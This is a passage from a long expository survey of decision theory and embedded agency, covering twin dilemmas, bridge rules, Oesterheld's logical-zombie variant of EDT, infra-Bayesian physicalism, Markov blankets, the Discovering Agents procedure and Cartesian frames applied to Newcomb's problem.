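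The same problem arises in a prisoner's dilemma between selfish twins. In Carlsmith's version, each of two identical programs can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, with the same payoffs as in Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma. Under CDT, both should take the $1,000 even if neither knows which one it is, and Carlsmith considers this advice crazy.

Agents may also know exactly which copy they are. Suppose one twin sees that it has a blue hat and the other sees that it has a red one, and the colour hardly affects how they reason. Or suppose whoever copied the agent changed the copy's values, so that one wants a flourishing society and the other wants paperclips. Each knows which it is, but their choices may still be closely correlated. An agent that is certain it has the blue hat can't reason that it might be the twin with the red one, so CDT again recommends defecting.

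Cooper and colleagues anticipate this difficulty in the case of twins with differently coloured shoes. They let an agent give credence to being a system whose observations differ from its own, as long as that system's policy depends on the agent's. With the payoffs from Dorothea's dilemma and a single choice for each twin, if the agent cares only about Dorothea's payoff and has a credence of 1/2 in being each twin, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 more than defecting. This is the verdict Carlsmith wants, but to reach it Dorothea has to reason as though she might be the twin in the other colour of shoes. She would be closer to counting both twins' outputs as her own than to being unsure where she is.

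Neal replies more simply that CDT's advice in these cases is correct. An agent that may be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, since its choice may cause the predictor to fill the box, but an agent that knows it isn't the simulation has no such reason. Neal also thinks that CDT is right to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. On this view, self-locating uncertainty was never meant to make CDT agree with EDT in every case. A causalist can add that a selfish agent takes both boxes because of its values, since it sees no benefit in a million dollars that goes to someone else.

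Neal supports his position with an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor samples the adults of Toronto and finds that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box. It puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box if the figure is 80% and in nobody's if it is 20%. A participant who considers herself typical expects to choose as the majority does with probability 0.8, so EDT values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. Neal attributes the correlation to common influences on the people of Toronto, such as their genes or the books they read, and he thinks common influences also explain the correlation when a predictor sorts people into categories. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma resembles this case more than it resembles the standard Newcomb problem.

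The comparison is persuasive when people are only loosely alike, because Torontonians who choose differently face identical boxes and can compare what they take home. Exact copies never allow that comparison, since no program that takes the $1,000 has a twin that sent the million. A causalist who recommends taking the $1,000 must rely on the claim that the other program would have done the same thing even if this one had chosen differently. Carlsmith, like Yudkowsky and Soares, would leave the case where the two programs choose differently out of the calculation because it is logically impossible.

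## Locating a given agent in a physical description

Thought experiments about simulations and twins usually specify which physical systems are copies of the agent. A real agent has to work this out for itself. Suppose it knows its observations and its algorithm, but its description of the world lists only particles or cells. It can't count its copies, or divide its credence among them, until it knows which arrangements of these are copies of it.

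### A world of nine tiles

In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger describes the general problem as designing a learner that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is learning about. His *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees a sequence of colours and has to predict the next ones. The colours come in groups of four. The first group Cai saw was cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta, and cyan turned up irregularly in the next three groups.

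Cai assumes that the world is a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, that it is the tile in the middle, and that each group of colours shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east. It still needs a rule that connects colours with shades, and laws that determine how the tiles change. Two combinations fit everything it has seen:

| | Bridge rule | Laws for the tiles |
|---|---|---|
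| Hypothesis A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | Several laws, with exceptions for tiles that have certain neighbours on either side |
| Hypothesis B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

The two hypotheses predict different colours from here on, so Cai has to decide how to weigh a simpler bridge rule against simpler physics. Bensinger argues that Cai must penalize complexity in both. Without a penalty for complicated bridge rules, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. But if Cai accepted only the very simplest bridge rules, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

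An agent also needs bridge rules for its outputs, to connect its decisions with the behaviour they produce. Its designers don't know the true physics with certainty, and its hardware may change, so Bensinger wants the agent to treat bridge rules as hypotheses it can revise, rather than have them all fixed in advance. In a sequel, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, he concedes that this is awkward. Designers may penalise complexity too much or too little in bridge hypotheses relative to physical ones, and a scheme that works for one brain may fail once someone extends its visual cortex onto new hardware.

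### Why both decision theories need a bridge rule

Oesterheld argued in 2017 that EDT and CDT both inherit this problem. If o is the agent's observation, EDT weights each possible world w by P(w|a, o) and CDT weights it by P(w|do(a), o). Either way, the agent has to know which worlds its observation supports.

Suppose there are five possible worlds, each with a prior probability of 1/5. Worlds 1 and 2 contain no agents, and world 3 contains agents but none that observes o. Worlds 4 and 5 each contain one agent that observes o, so an agent that observes o assigns each of these two worlds probability 1/2. If the agent in world 4 takes act a and the agent in world 5 takes act b, then doing a is conclusive evidence of being in world 4. An agent that follows EDT and prefers world 4 does a.

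The calculation is simple because it starts from a list of the worlds that contain an agent observing o, and making that list requires a bridge rule. This requirement doesn't come up in the model of Everitt and colleagues, because whoever supplies the model's probabilities for percepts has already applied a bridge rule.

### Two problems with buttons

Oesterheld uses two examples to show how much can depend on the bridge rule. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same utility function sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility if agent 1 does it and destroys 50 units if agent 2 does. The deciding agent knows that agent 1 is an instance of itself.

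If it is certain that it isn't agent 2, CDT recommends pressing, for a gain of 1. If it gives probability q to being agent 2, pressing gains

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 50 = 1 − 51q,

so CDT recommends pressing only if q is below about 0.02. An agent that thinks it equally likely to be either one expects to lose 24.5 by pressing, and refrains.

EDT can recommend refraining even to an agent that is certain it is agent 1. Let Δ be the amount by which its pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses. Pressing then changes expected utility by 1 − 50Δ, which is negative if Δ is above 0.02 and equals −49 if the two agents always act alike. An agent that might be agent 2 has even more reason to refrain, because pressing as agent 2 changes expected utility by −50 + Δ. So if the correlation is strong enough, an agent that follows EDT does not have to settle whether agent 2 is an instance of itself.

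One Button Per World puts the two agents in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. The button in world 1 creates 1 unit of utility and the button in world 2 destroys 50. Again, the agent in world 1 is certainly an instance of the agent that has to choose. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely beforehand and the act is no evidence about which is actual. If the agent in world 2 also counts as an instance, the observation doesn't rule out either world, and pressing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If it doesn't count, nobody in world 2 is making this observation, so the agent concludes that world 1 is actual and presses.

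| Problem | Status of the other agent | Gain from pressing under CDT | Gain from pressing under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | Certainly not an instance | 1 | −49 |
| One Button Per Agent | An instance, and equally likely to be the one choosing | −24.5 | −49 |
| One Button Per World | Not an instance | 1 | 1 |
| One Button Per World | An instance | −24.5 | −24.5 |

The EDT figures for One Button Per Agent assume that the two agents always act alike. Correlation doesn't help in One Button Per World, however similar the agents are, because each agent considers what its act is evidence for only after its observation has ruled out the world in which the other agent would have pressed.

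This limits the claim of MacDermott and colleagues that evidentialists need not distinguish between choosing an act and choosing an algorithm's output. One Button Per Agent shows why they often don't need to. But an evidentialist who updates on observations also has to identify the observer, and in One Button Per World the advice depends entirely on that identification.

One could treat the matter as ordinary uncertainty and assign probability c to the hypothesis that the agent in world 2 is an instance. Pressing is then worth (1 − 50c)/(1 + c), so the agent should press only if c is below 0.02. This makes sense if there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about. Oesterheld suspects there isn't, because he sees no way to test whether a given physical process implements a given algorithm.

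### Whether a rock can run any program

Philosophers had already debated this question in connection with the theory that the mind is a program. In an appendix to a book of 1988, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that says which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof for a machine without inputs that alternates between states A and B:

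1. Observe a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Signals from outside constantly alter the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s1 be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on.
3. Define a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6".
4. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, it has done what the automaton does.

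The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. John Searle similarly argued in The New York Review of Books that just about anything can be described in computational terms, and that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* reconstructs his reasoning from the premise that if many different materials can realise a program, then everything can.

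Oesterheld thinks it uncontroversial that a world containing only rocks contains no agents. But if a rock implements every automaton, it also implements one that is observing o. An agent that tries to update on observing o then could not rule out any world with a rock in it.

Chalmers objects that implementing an automaton requires more than going through the right sequence of states once. If the system is in a state that stands for A, it must go into a state that stands for B, however it came to be in the first state. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because a slightly different environment at 12:03 might have knocked it into some other state. An automaton also has rules for states that it doesn't reach on a particular run, such as "C is followed by D". Putnam's mapping doesn't match any state of the rock to C, so it leaves open what would follow C. Chalmers does not object that Putnam's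 states are unnatural, since he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

Chalmers then shows that these requirements are easier to meet than they seem. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Let the clock states stand for A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and for C, D and whatever comes next when it is at 2. The system now makes every transition reliably, and it would have gone from C to D if someone had set the dial to 2. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. In response, Chalmers ties implementation to a more suitable class of automata, for which he argues the requirement is very demanding.

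Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. This may be enough for someone who thinks that a system's experience can't depend on transitions that never happen, but it isn't enough for an agent making a choice. Suppose a mapping matches a rock's states over seven minutes to a run of the agent's algorithm that ends in "press". If the algorithm had ended in "refrain", the rock would have gone through the same states, and the theorist would have needed a different mapping. Since nothing about the rock depends on the choice, the agent can ignore the rock when choosing.

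Less extreme cases remain difficult. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir discusses systems that implement several complex automata at once and asks whether any theory of implementation can avoid this result. The agent in world 2 might be such a system, and the chooser's algorithm could be only one of the automata it implements.

Oesterheld considers a pragmatic criterion, under which a process implements an algorithm to the extent that its results correlate with the algorithm's output. He finds it inadequate as an account of which systems share one's experience, because different algorithms can have the same output. Merge sort and insertion sort, two ways of sorting a list, always give the same result but reach it by different steps. A commenter objects that if there is no fact about whether an algorithm exists in the world, there is no objectively correct decision theory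 either. Oesterheld is willing to accept this, and suggests that decision theories may resemble priors, axioms and ultimate goals, for which justifications eventually run out.

### A fictional copy in every world

Oesterheld proposes a variant of EDT that doesn't require working out which worlds contain the agent. The theorist adds to every possible world a non-physical copy of the agent that affects nothing, and the agent acts as if it were certain that it is this copy. Oesterheld calls the copy a logical zombie, a term he takes from Benja Fallenstein, and stresses that it is a useful fiction. Since every world now contains the agent, the agent's existence rules out none of them. The agent compares acts by how the copy's choice correlates with what happens in the physical world.

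In One Button Per Agent, the agent refrains from pressing, because if the copy presses then both physical agents probably press too. In One Button Per World, it takes both worlds into account and again refrains. Oesterheld says it would do so even if world 2 very obviously contained no implementation of its algorithm. Refraining still requires some correlation between the copy's pressing and agent 2's. If the copy's pressing makes agent 1 certain to press in world 1, and raises the probability that agent 2 presses in world 2 by Δ, pressing gains 0.5 − 25Δ, so the agent should press if Δ is below 0.02. The agent no longer needs a bridge rule, but it does need an estimate of Δ.

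The proposal has other problems. The agent gives weight to worlds it would rule out if it took its own existence into account, which Oesterheld admits is often counterintuitive. It also shares EDT's trouble with the five-and-ten problem. Oesterheld worries that the proposal is in one way a very bad answer to the original question, because it identifies the agent with fictions instead of the systems that actually run its algorithm. But worlds the agent can't influence don't distort its choices, since they add the same amount to the value of every act.

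CDT cannot use this device, because the fictional copy has no physical effects and a causal agent that identified with it would be indifferent between all its acts. Oesterheld argues more generally that an agent without control through correlation can take account of its influence on another system's behaviour only by giving some credence to being that system. This explains why Cooper and colleagues had to let Dorothea think she might be Theodora. A causalist could say that the fictional copy "logically causes" what the physical systems do, but this amounts to adopting something like FDT.

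Wei Dai replied that the evidential form of UDT had done this from the start, and that he couldn't see what the fictional copies added. Oesterheld largely agreed. He said that his rule was probably equivalent to the most natural evidential theory of this kind, but that he had come to it for a different reason. He thought others had abandoned ordinary EDT mainly because of medical cases such as the smoking lesion, which he doesn't regard as counterexamples. He considers the bridge problem a better reason for abandoning it.

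### Asking what depends on the output

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, tries to give a mathematical answer to the question of where the agent is. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, starts from a problem with learners such as AIXI, which prefer short hypotheses about their own inputs. Such a learner must combine the laws of physics with a long "bridge rule" for extracting camera pixels from quantum fields, and this distorts which hypotheses it finds plausible. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over the camera. Because the learner describes everything in terms of pixels, "physics changes when every pixel goes black" is only slightly longer than "physics stays the same". In the language of physics, a black image in one particular camera is a very complicated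 event, and no sensible theory would make the laws of nature depend on it.

Their alternative uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong in detail. Such an agent can hold a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one a Bayesian holds, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across that set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working version for simple decision problems and found that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

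A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory is a joint belief about the physical history of the universe and a table that gives an output for every program under consideration. The agent may be unsure which table is correct. The belief can link the history to the table. For example, an agent that has typed a program into a computer believes that the number on the screen will match the program's entry in the table.

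The central operation, the bridge transform, turns a joint belief of this kind into a belief about three things: the physical history, the correct table, and the set of tables that the physical history leaves open. If every table in that set has the same output for a program, the universe is running that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the example of 7 × 9. If the set includes tables with different answers, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

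The transform allows a set only if replacing one table in it with another, while keeping the physical history the same, gives a result that the original belief still permits. In effect, this compares the physical worlds that the hypothesis predicts if a program outputs 0 with those it predicts if the program outputs 1. If the predictions are the same, there is no reason to think that the universe is running the program, but if they have no worlds in common, the universe is certainly running it.

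In intermediate cases, the program is running with some probability. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. Whichever the output, the lamp has at least a 0.2 chance of being on and at least a 0.2 chance of being off. Cases in which the program isn't running can therefore account for at most 0.4 of the probability, so the probability that it is running is at least 0.6.

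An agent that knows its own source code can use it to find itself in a physical description. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with "red room" as the input and "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand" as possible outputs. If the physical world would differ depending on which output the program gave, then the universe is running the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. The agent needs no separate rule about retinas or camera pixels.

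The same test applies to One Button Per World. The agent in world 2 is an instance of the chooser if, according to the hypothesis, the position of its button depends on the output of the chooser's program for this observation. An ordinary rock fails because its history would be the same for either output. A machine that uses different steps can pass if the chooser believes that the two programs always give the same output. The test therefore treats merge sort and insertion sort alike, which is reasonable for a theory of choice even if Oesterheld is right that it would be a poor theory of experience.

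The agent still needs to know which physical events depend on which programs. When Filan asked where this knowledge comes from, Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but allows any links between programs and physics, and narrows them down through experience. In this theory, beliefs about dependence therefore serve the function of a bridge rule. An advantage over Bensinger's scheme is that designers don't have to set separate penalties for two kinds of hypothesis.

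Unlike self-indication, the theory doesn't require counting copies. Kosoy argues that such a count has no clear meaning. Two servers running a program in different rooms look like two copies of it, but it is less clear how many copies there are if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. In her theory, the universe either runs the program on a given input or doesn't, perhaps with some probability, and running it 80 times is the same as running it once.

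Kosoy has said that the construction needs sets of distributions. With a single distribution, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running. The probabilities of the outputs are then fixed, so swapping one table for another nearly always gives a result inconsistent with the belief.

Kosoy and Appel also evaluate policies differently from UDT. They don't want an agent to take responsibility for copies of itself that someone has given false memories, because an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory. So when they evaluate a policy, they suppose that it changes the agent's output for a history only if the universe has also run the agent's program at every earlier point in that history. They describe this definition as tentative, and they have not yet proved that their agents learn faster than Cartesian ones.

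The main objection to the bridge transform is that it restricts what an agent can value. The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. An agent that prepares for the worst case must therefore never consider it worse for more programs to run, an odd consequence that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. A selfish agent must then regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never regard an additional copy of itself with a different history as harmful. Human values don't seem to fit this principle, since people can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

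In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and said that every solution she knew required accepting something strange. She still considered the theory her best guess. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by starting from the cases in which as few programs are running as the hypothesis permits. Kosoy and Appel had already considered this kind of repair, but objected that a more detailed description of the world would no longer reliably refine the agent's conclusions about which programs are running. They expected this to interfere with learning.

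### Starting from the agent's choices

Taylor's "critical agential" account begins with an agent that can observe, think and act, whereas decision theorists usually begin with a physical world and look for agents in it. She treats physics as a set of hypotheses that the agent could refute by acting and observing the result. "If I strike this match, it will light" is such a hypothesis for anyone who can strike the match. "I will take action A" can't be a law for the agent, because the agent can make it false at will.

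The agent can also form hypotheses about its own hardware. Taylor defines "I effectively run on computer C" as a claim that would be refuted by a policy and a time at which the agent's observation or action would differ from the computer's. She doesn't claim that this captures everything "running on a computer" might mean. An agent can effectively run on several computers at once, so the definition covers copies without having to pick out the real one.

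Taylor argues that the agent can't refute the hypothesis by predicting what C will do and then doing something else. An agent running on C can't simulate C's first t steps before C has gone past step t, so it learns what C does at that time only after it has acted. A faster machine outside could run a second C and report the result to the first, but the report would be an input that affects what C does, so the machine would need the content of the report before it could compute it.

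The agent works out what its beliefs imply about each policy and chooses the policy with the best implied result. Suppose it gets 10 if a twin computer cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. It believes that it runs on computer C, and that the twin has the same initial state and receives the same observations. These beliefs imply that if it cooperates, both computers cooperate and it gets 10, and if it defects, both defect and it gets 1. An agent using Taylor's rule therefore cooperates, and it also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Taylor later acknowledged that the rule closely resembles EDT, and that it is open to spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem unless the agent is designed to do whatever it has proved it won't do.

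A commenter objected that if a predictor can work out the agent's choice from the outside, then the choice is determined, whatever the agent believes. Taylor compares the predictor's and the agent's points of view to frames of reference in physics, in which different observers can correctly assign different speeds to the same object. The commenter replied that relativity doesn't make determinism relative to an observer. Taylor's account of choice doesn't depend on the comparison, because it requires only the weaker claim that an agent doesn't know its decision before making it.

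The account still needs bridge rules. To test a hypothesis about a program by typing numbers into a terminal, the agent has to assume that the terminal is connected to that program, which Taylor calls a bridge condition. The agent can usually check such conditions by experiment. But in One Button Per World, if the two rooms look the same and pressing the button is the only possible experiment, the agent can't find out which machine it runs on until it has pressed. Taylor notes that her rule is ambiguous for an agent with only partial knowledge, so the agent needs a further rule for weighing the two possibilities before it can decide whether to press.

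## Deriving an agent's boundary from a model of the world

An agent looking for copies of itself can start from a program or an observation that it knows to be its own. Someone who has only a model of the world, such as a list of variables and how they influence one another, has no such starting point and needs a criterion for identifying the agent, its inputs and its outputs. The criteria below are based on statistical separation, information that persists at a distance, and behaviour that adapts to its consequences.

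### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the variables inside it from those outside. If b is the state of the blanket, i the internal state and x the external state, then

P(i, x|b) = P(i|b) P(x|b).

Someone who knows the state of the blanket can therefore learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The free energy principle, a theory of how living systems persist, uses blankets to separate them from their surroundings. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) divides the blanket into sensory states and active states, which would serve as the agent's inputs and outputs. To apply the criterion, one takes a joint probability distribution over all the variables and searches for sets of variables that satisfy the equation.

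The parasite that sometimes moves its host's hand provides a test. Suppose the agent's deliberation is inside the blanket, the parasite is outside, and the urge to pet is the sensory state. If the hand's movement is the active state, the equation fails. Among agents with the urge whose hands move, all the healthy ones decided to pet the kitten, but only 0.5/0.65 ≈ 77% of the infected ones did, so infection is still informative about the decision. If the nerve signal is the active state, the equation holds, because the signal already reveals the decision. The criterion therefore rules out the hand's movement as the active state, and that movement is also the event that caused EDT's error.

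However, too many other candidates also satisfy the equation. When Emmy sees a light and switches on a lamp, the events form a chain from her retina through her brain, nerve and finger to the lamp. Each link in a chain screens off what comes before it from what comes after. The retina and nerve therefore form a blanket around her brain, and the retina and finger form a blanket around her brain and nerve. The equation can't be used to choose between them.

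*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports this objection and the complaint that finding a blanket in real data depends on substantial modelling decisions. It replies that many criticisms apply only to fixed blankets, whereas the boundaries of interesting systems usually move. A moving blanket can follow an organism that replaces its matter, but it doesn't reduce the number of candidates.

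Other defenders make the problem of too many blankets worse. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers critics who doubt that interesting systems have blankets by arguing that essentially all systems have them as the number of dimensions grows. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) also says that blankets are rare only in small systems. If they are right, having a blanket doesn't distinguish an agent from a rock.

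Physical separation doesn't guarantee a blanket either. According to *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), the founding papers assumed that a blanket arises when the inside and the outside have no direct connection. Suppose a device tosses a fair coin every second, and two lamps, each wired only to the device, show the result of the previous toss. The lamps always match, so someone who knows only the current toss should give probability 1/2 to both showing heads, but the equation requires 1/4. The device's present state therefore doesn't screen the lamps off from each other, even though the device is the only link between them.

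*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) discusses Bruineberg and colleagues' distinction between two uses of Markov blankets. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for statistical inference, and the equation alone establishes only this kind. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be, or to approximate, a real boundary, such as the one around a cell.

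### Information that survives at a distance

Another criterion starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far away. A distant star's gravity depends on its mass and the position of its centre of mass, not on the motion of its plasma. Similarly, when a laptop calculates 5 × 12 + 3 and displays "63", someone across the room can read the number but can't detect the voltage in any particular transistor.

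Applying the criterion requires a detailed model of the world and a decision about what counts as far away. One then averages over the noisy variables in between, such as the air molecules in the room. The system's output is the information about it that still matters at a distance, and its input is the information about distant things that still matters to it.

The exact position of the boundary therefore matters less on the input side. Emmy's eye, its light-sensitive cells and her optic nerve all carry much the same information about distant objects, so a boundary at any of them gives nearly the same inputs. Because her inputs are facts about distant things and the signals that reach her are noisy, she can also be unsure what her inputs are.

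Like Markov blankets, the criterion has difficulty distinguishing agents from other things, since stars also have outputs in this sense. It also makes an agent's output depend on who is observing the agent. If Newcomb's predictor can scan a brain from across the room, the agent's disposition makes a difference at a distance and so is part of its output. Without the scanner, only the agent's movements might count. Intervening on the output would then favour taking one box with the scanner and two boxes without it.

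### Adaptation to changed consequences

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose that an agent is anything that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them, so it counts as an agent.

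Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, and it slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

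The procedure needs a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. As in the graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use to classify decision theories, each variable in the model has its own mechanism. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Vary one variable or mechanism at a time, holding all but one of the others fixed, and record whether the remaining one changes. Repeating this for every pair gives the causal graph.
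2. For each mechanism to which the mouse's rule responds, cut the effects of the corresponding variable on everything after it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. It therefore values its position only as a means.
3. Cut the effects of the mouse's choice. If its rule then stops adapting to the location of the cheese, it had been adapting because of what the choice would bring about.
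4. Label the choice a decision and getting the cheese its goal.

Changes to a mechanism have to last over many trials so that the mouse can learn about them. The procedure outputs a graph showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that this graph is correct under certain assumptions, mainly that agents choose optimally in every situation and break ties in a fixed way, and that the experimenter can change every mechanism freely. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure may label something a decision when it isn't one.

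The result also depends on how much of a system's history one includes. If someone rewires a heater so it cools the room, an existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the process that trains a machine by rewards as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces.

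Unlike the other two criteria, this one distinguishes agents from rocks, but it can identify decisions only among the variables on the list. In the parasite example, if the list includes both the nerve signal and the hand's movement, the procedure labels the signal a decision, because the hand's response to the signal doesn't adapt to the payoffs. If the list omits the signal, the hand's movement is the only candidate. The graph then contains an arrow from the parasite to the supposed decision. Arrows into a decision represent information available to the agent, so the graph would wrongly imply that the agent knows whether it is infected. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the hand's movement isn't an optimal choice when a parasite causes it, but an experimenter who doesn't know about the nerve may not realise that.

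### Options, environments and worlds

In their work on Cartesian frames, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that something can choose freely, rather than trying to detect agents. The mathematics describes what follows from that choice and how different frames for the same worlds are related. They write a frame as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and a possible world in each cell.

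*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with an agent that may carry an umbrella:

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A fact about the world is a set of worlds in which it holds. The agent's powers over a fact S have these definitions:

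- The agent can ensure S if S holds in every world of some row.
- It can prevent S if S holds in no world of some row.
- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe S if, for any two options, it also has an option that has the same result as the first wherever S holds and the same result as the second wherever S fails.

In this frame, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, because the third row ensures a match and the fourth prevents one. It can observe rain because the table contains every way of making the umbrella depend on the weather. Without the last two rows, it would still control the umbrella but could not observe rain.

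Adding one column can remove all of an agent's control in this sense. Suppose a third column represents a world where a meteor destroys the earth before the agent is born. The agent can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, so it controls nothing. But it can still ensure that, if no meteor strikes, it has an umbrella.

No agent can both observe and control the same fact S, provided that the environment has at least one option. If an agent could do both, it would have an option a that ensures S and an option b that prevents it. Since it can observe S, it would also have an option c that has the same result as b wherever S holds and the same result as a wherever S fails. In any column of the table, S either holds or fails when the agent chooses c. If S holds, the result is the same as for b, so S fails. If S fails, the result is the same as for a, so S holds. Both cases are contradictions.

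The definition of observation has odd consequences in extreme cases. An agent with only one option observes everything, because it has no two different options to combine. An agent that controls everything observes nothing except what is true or false in every world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts this because it defines an input as whatever the agent can make its choice depend on. Under this definition, if a boundary gives the agent control over a fact, the agent can no longer observe that fact.

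### Newcomb's problem in two frames

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is perfect. One frame lists the agent's acts as its options and lets the environment choose the contents of the opaque box. Another lists dispositions as the agent's options and gives the environment only one option, which is to fill the box according to the agent's disposition. Replacing each world with its payoff gives:

| The agent takes | Frame of acts: box full | Frame of acts: box empty | Frame of dispositions |
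|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the frame of acts, taking both boxes is better whether the opaque box is full or empty. But a perfect predictor rules out two of that frame's four worlds: the one where the agent takes both boxes and the opaque box is full, and the one where the agent takes only the opaque box and it is empty. The frame of dispositions doesn't contain those two worlds, so taking only the opaque box is better there. In this frame, the agent controls whether the opaque box contains the million, so the agent can't observe its contents.

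Both frames come from a larger one, in which an imaginary agent chooses both the act and the contents of the box, so the agent has four options and its environment has one. Garrabrant and colleagues define two ways to derive a smaller agent from a larger one. Externalising moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, as when we treat one player as the agent and the rest of the team as its environment. Externalising the contents of the box gives the frame of acts. Committing removes some of the agent's options. Committing to the two combinations that the predictor allows gives the frame of dispositions.

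If a frame may contain only worlds that can occur, a perfect predictor leaves just two, and each act leads to the same world in both columns. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames that differ only in duplicate rows or columns as equivalent, so the frame of acts is then equivalent to the frame of dispositions. A causalist would refuse to exclude the other worlds, because they think the million would still be there if the agent took both boxes.

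The disagreement remains even if the predictor is imperfect. If it is right 99% of the time, all four worlds can occur, and there are still two ways to sort them into columns. If the columns are a full box and an empty box, taking both boxes is better in each column. If the columns are a correct and an incorrect prediction, taking one box yields $1,000,000 when the prediction is correct and nothing when it is incorrect, while taking both yields $1,000 and $1,001,000 respectively. If the prediction is correct with probability 0.99 whatever the agent does, the two acts then have the same values as under EDT, and taking one box is better. The two versions have the same acts and worlds, and differ only in what stays fixed when the agent changes its act.

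Garrabrant and colleagues don't make these comparisons. They use Newcomb's problem only to explain what a decision matrix is, with acts as the rows and the contents of the box as the columns. They hope their framework will help with Savage's problem of small worlds, which is whether the best act in a coarse description of a decision is still the best in a more detailed one. They also want to study with it how the rationality of groups relates to that of their members. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says that the theory is about what agents' options are, not what agents should do, so the theory can't settle which of the two frames for Newcomb's problem to use.

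### When the best policy depends on the boundary

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the choice of boundary affects standard results. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that shrinks the image on a game's screen before using it to choose a move. One can treat the shrinking as part of the agent or the environment. The program behaves the same either way, but the theoretical value of a move can differ.

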